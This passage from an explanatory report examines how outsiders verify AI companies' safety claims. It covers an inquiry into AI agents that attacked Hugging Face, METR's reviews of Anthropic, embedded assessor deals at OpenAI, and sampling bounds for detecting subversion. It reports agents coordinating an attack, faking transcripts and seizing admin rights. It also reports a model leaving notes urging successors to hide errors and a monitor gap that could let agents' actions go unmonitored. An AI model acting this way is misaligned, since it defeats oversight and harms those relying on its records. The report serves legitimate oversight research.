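The agents had also tampered with the evidence. Some had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. The team found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it, so they may have been able to alter old messages.

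Reading the records was harder still. A single transcript could run to millions of words or word fragments, so the team gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing. About 5% of the attackers were copies of the same model. The analysis agents missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to accept the attackers' excuses. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk calling the AI analysis "very credulous". According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one of the investigators half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". The team could not have read so much in six days without AI, but it had to accept many of the agents' summaries without checking them.

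Wijk and colleagues were careful about which conclusions this evidence could support.

| What they found | What they would not rule out |
|---|---|
| Agents coordinated the attack on a shared message board | That the agents had deleted or edited some messages |
| Agents faked parts of at least 96 transcripts in small, obvious tests | That the agents had also faked records in ways that were harder to spot |
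| About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol | That a few came from other models |
| No case in which the analysis agents lied | That the analysis agents had lied without being noticed |

Most of these weaknesses do not undermine the positive findings. If a tenth of the messages were missing, the rest would still show that hundreds of agents worked together. But a single missing message could disprove a claim of absence, so the team was sensible to refuse to make such claims.

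OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. The team had given the company more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published verbatim, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The researchers say they noted every important redaction. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders and that this influenced how they drafted the report, but they stand by its conclusions.

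Outsiders still know much less about questions beyond the agreed scope. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers why the company's safeguards failed, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not confirm its claims.

### Reading Anthropic's evidence

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) rejected the argument in the company's February risk report about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR claimed that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, not that the risk was high.

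In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report, using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who have only the host's document can find errors in its reasoning but are unlikely to notice facts the host left out.

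METR had much better access for its next review, an 11-week assessment in which it interviewed staff and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A host that allows this much access runs a real risk of being contradicted, so METR's agreement that the risk was low carries more weight than if it had reviewed only the Risk Report.

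The same access supported METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR's May review had noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions, so by its own standards this figure deserves little weight.

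Readers can't check much of the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where the important gaps were. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would help rivals go faster too, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

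Under this arrangement, outsiders see only the result, as with the information barrier that Norway and Britain built for warheads. But the two governments had agreed in advance how a measurement would produce a green or red light, whereas METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion, so a second team with the same access would be a useful check, even if the evidence stayed secret.

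### What the law can compel

METR needed an invitation for all this work. A law can give reviewers access that a company would prefer to refuse, and the European Union has gone further than most governments in requiring such access. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

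The Commission chooses the experts and can ask for the source code as well as use of the model. The two articles contain no exception for trade secrets, though officials must keep what they learn confidential. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

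These powers are much stronger than METR's, but they are designed for investigating a known model. Neither article expressly gives officials the right to enter the data centre where a company trained the model. The Act also exempts most research and development done before a model goes on the market. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a similar model could fall outside these powers.

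Incomplete disclosure is a problem here too, because even officials who can demand any document about a model must first know that the model exists. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but it relies on the company to report the figure. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures or to establish that companies had disclosed all the relevant training runs.

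American states have relied more on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act relies mainly on companies' own safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and companies can remove trade secrets from what they publish. In California, a 2025 bill, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered. Another, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither bill would have forced a developer to give an auditor access. A register could help exclude incompetent or compromised auditors, but a good auditor would still need a right to see the developer's records.

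On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company that withholds records from its auditor may be breaking the accord, but the accord gives the auditor no legal power to obtain them. The longer visits that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to that autumn also depended on the companies' consent.

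## Assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a company with some access to its internal systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day. He spoke of "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

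The main argument for such access is that testing a finished model comes too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal exercise, so no test of a finished product could have caught it.

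### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits.

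METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outsiders published, but Anthropic apparently made concessions during the negotiations.

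The ban on customer data should make little difference to claims about what happens inside the company. The other two exclusions could matter more. Some model designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, so an assessor who can't see the design may not know how much of the reasoning the written record captures. If a company has its lawyers investigate an incident, it may be able to keep the results from its assessors. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used either exclusion to hide a problem.

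Most of Anthropic's other assessors get much less access than METR, which is alone in the top of the company's three tiers. Assessors in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier get less information, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on these terms. A favourable report from the lowest tier is weaker evidence than the same report from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic blocked an unfavourable one.

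Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Assessors are supposed to see the evidence on the public's behalf. An earlier METR project shows what they can add. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the company's own estimate was to two.

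METR published that comparison in November, but it didn't result from the October agreement. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the project was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it, ETV Bharat reported. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of the embedded work in its report on that work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

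### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a small version of the idea before making its promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI laptops never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The two organisations couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't checked this.

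On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each on different terms.

**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement at length. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and sample checkpoints, monitoring records and rollouts, which are records of single attempts at a task. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

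**Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods their developers use to align and control them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code and data, and training records that include the models' reasoning and scores. But this access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

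**Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing some of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The team can use at least one internal OpenAI model, but can publish results only about released models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report.

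**Goodfire** studies the calculations inside models to work out why they behave as they do. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

The rule on internal models could hide the kind of problem that led to these agreements. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, the board committee would hear of it but the public would not.

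The OpenAI pilots are too recent to have produced reports. Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027, and Apollo's four-month pilot runs until at least mid-March.

### The terms as a form of managed access

Nearly every restriction in these agreements has a counterpart in arms inspections.

| Term at the AI company | Counterpart in managed access | Effect on a clean result |
|---|---|---|
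| METR examines one selected training run | The host chooses the site | The result doesn't cover other runs |
| Apollo interviews approved employees | Officials escort inspectors' interviews or decide who answers | A problem known only to other employees may stay hidden |
| OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | The host refuses an inspector a visa | The team may lack the person most likely to recognise a problem |
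| The company redacts the report | The host bans cameras | Readers can't check the evidence for themselves |
| Transluce reports refused requests | Inspectors record denied access | Readers can see what the result leaves out |

Some of the restrictions do less damage than they would in an arms inspection. METR's run is the largest of its kind at OpenAI, and a company that has to offer its largest run is less able to pick a harmless one. A camera ban can cause inspectors to miss a violation, but redacting a report hardly affects the chance that an assessor finds a problem, because the assessor has already studied the evidence. Redaction does make outsiders rely more on the assessor's judgement and honesty.

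Embedded assessors also have far more time than chemical inspectors. They can follow up a strange answer the next week or wait for a colleague to return from holiday. Apollo's questions are also mainly about misbehaviour by a model, rather than by the company. OpenAI has its own reasons to find out whether its models are working against it, so it may be a more willing host for that investigation than a government hiding a weapons programme. Its interests diverge from the assessors' over how much to tell outsiders.

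The comparison fails most seriously on who decides whether an inspection takes place. A member of the chemical weapons treaty can't lawfully refuse a challenge inspection, and it doesn't choose who sends the inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, and no treaty or law obliges them to invite the same ones back. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes a report.

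An assessor may hesitate to publish something that would end its access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access. If it finds a serious problem in January, it will have to weigh reporting the problem bluntly against the risk of losing that second visit. METR has admitted that similar worries influenced how it wrote earlier reports.

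### Two claims about subversion

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that a developer should be able to support four claims before it continues to build more powerful models. They all concern subversion, by which Apollo means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
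2. Strong tests indicate that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo assess versions of all four. The first and third are absence claims, and they need quite different evidence.

To test the claim about training, assessors have to find out which behaviour earned high scores. Suppose a model has to repair a program, and an automatic grader checks only whether the program passes its tests. A model that switches off its monitor and then tampers with the tests may score as well as one that does the repair. Training would then reinforce the tampering even if nobody intended it. UA.News describes a related case, published by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking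 from users.

Assessors can look for such incentives by reading the graders' code and comparing the scores of rollouts that contain subversion with those of similar rollouts that don't. They can also ask early and late checkpoints the same question to see whether the behaviour becomes more common. OpenAI has agreed to supply most of this material for the models Apollo examines, so the claim about training is probably the easier of the two to test.

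Reading rollouts at random could still miss a badly designed task. If a task accounts for one rollout in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 rollouts has about a 10% chance of including it. A better method is to read some rollouts from every type of task, but then Apollo has to know that its list of types is complete. Even a sound finding that training didn't reward subversion wouldn't rule out a model that attempts it, because the model might pick up the habit from something other than its scores, such as the text it learned from.

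The claim about internal use is harder to confirm because it includes the word "never", so a single case would disprove it. Assessors would need a complete record of what every copy of the model did inside the company, including copies that ran without permission, and they would have to recognise subversion wherever it occurred. Apollo's access covers particular models during particular periods, so at best it could support a claim that those models made no recognisable attempt at subversion in those periods.

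### What 10,000 clean rollouts rule out

No team can read every rollout from a large training run, so assessors have to take samples, as inspectors would with a data centre's network records. If they draw n rollouts at random, recognise every case of subversion they read and find none, they can be 95% confident that the share of rollouts containing a case is below roughly:

3 / n

With 10,000 clean rollouts, this bound is about 0.03%, which still allows up to 30,000 cases in a run of 100 million rollouts. If the assessors recognise only half of the cases they read, the bound doubles to 0.06%, or 60,000 cases.

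If 100 million records included those of 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, a random sample of 10,000 records would miss all of those agents about 93% of the time. The assessors would have to read 95 million records to have a 95% chance of including one particular record.

None of these bounds holds if the company selects the rollouts, because it could leave out the bad ones, or its staff might innocently choose those that are easiest to export. METR's agreement lets it sample the selected run itself, so it can avoid this problem for that run as long as METR knows the collection it draws from is complete.

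Assessors can do much better by searching where subversion is most likely. Suppose that 300 of 100 million records of internal use contain a case of subversion, and that a monitor flags 90% of those records and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 270 real cases and about 100,000 harmless records. A random sample of 10,000 flagged records would include about 27 cases, while a random sample of 10,000 from all the records would most likely include none.

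This works only for behaviour that the monitor can detect. A model that has learned to avoid the monitor won't appear in the flagged records, and the weakness that METR and Redwood found in the summer shows that OpenAI's monitor had at least one large gap. Apollo's claim about internal use therefore depends on its claim about detection. If assessors can show that the monitor catches nearly every attempt, including deliberate attacks by a test team, a low number of flagged cases is good evidence for the claim about internal use. Otherwise, the number may be low only because the monitor isn't working.

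### Critics and the companies' replies

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages.

An assessor can ask for a document only if it knows or suspects that the document exists. A careless remark in a chat channel might reveal an incident that nobody wrote up, or a second training run unknown to the assessor. Chat messages are also useful because staff wrote them for one another before any assessor asked. METR used informal Slack polls as well as interviews in its November assessment of Anthropic, according to The Indian Express.

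OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those most important for assessing timely safety claims. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

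The companies also worry that an assessor could take trade secrets to a rival. The concern is reasonable because METR works with several competing companies, and it may justify confining laptops to the building or withholding a model's architecture. It is a weaker reason for barring assessors from reading messages on those laptops, particularly as OpenAI can redact what the assessors publish. A better reason might be that some chat channels contain personal matters and legal advice, but OpenAI could exclude those channels and open the rest.

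Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers the four organisations good choices, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the promise. Transluce likewise describes its own access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Since OpenAI calls this a first phase, the fairest test will be whether the second phase is broader.

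Anthropic's terms have critics too, although they object more to the staffing than to the access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He says they would receive as many documents as employees do and spend most of their time keeping up, so some things would go unreviewed. His objection is stronger against a general finding that Anthropic is safe than against a narrow one. Six people can thoroughly investigate one incident or one monitoring system in a few months, if they can choose which.

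Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising the work around specific safety claims that assessors try to verify or disprove. This would help with the staffing problem and make it clearer what a report covers. But if the company has to agree to each claim, it can exclude awkward ones. Apollo warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

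### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 1 October the company said an investigation had confirmed that three people, whom it didn't name, had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

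Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes he was actually dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

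Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

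OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns, and said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

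The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI hasn't described the information or the breaches, possibly for legal reasons. The researchers have given more detail, but they can report only what OpenAI told them. In November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, which counts against Korbak's fear that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end the relationship, though METR got less than it had asked for.

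For other employees, the uncertainty may matter as much as the answer. Suppose 20 employees know about a problem their company hasn't disclosed, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that at least one does is about 88%. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 2%, the overall chance drops to about 33%. The assessor's list of refusals wouldn't show this drop, because the company would have hidden no documents and refused no requests.

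In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers asked the company to keep its promise on embedded assessors and to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls clear rules "a key early test". According to a staff memo that OpenAI released, the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

The rules that Apollo and OpenAI agreed on in November are clearer. Employees on the approved list know that they may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee can't report something to them in confidence. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

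Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes and gives Apollo a reason to look for supporting records. But if an event left no record, an employee may be the only source, and readers would then learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.
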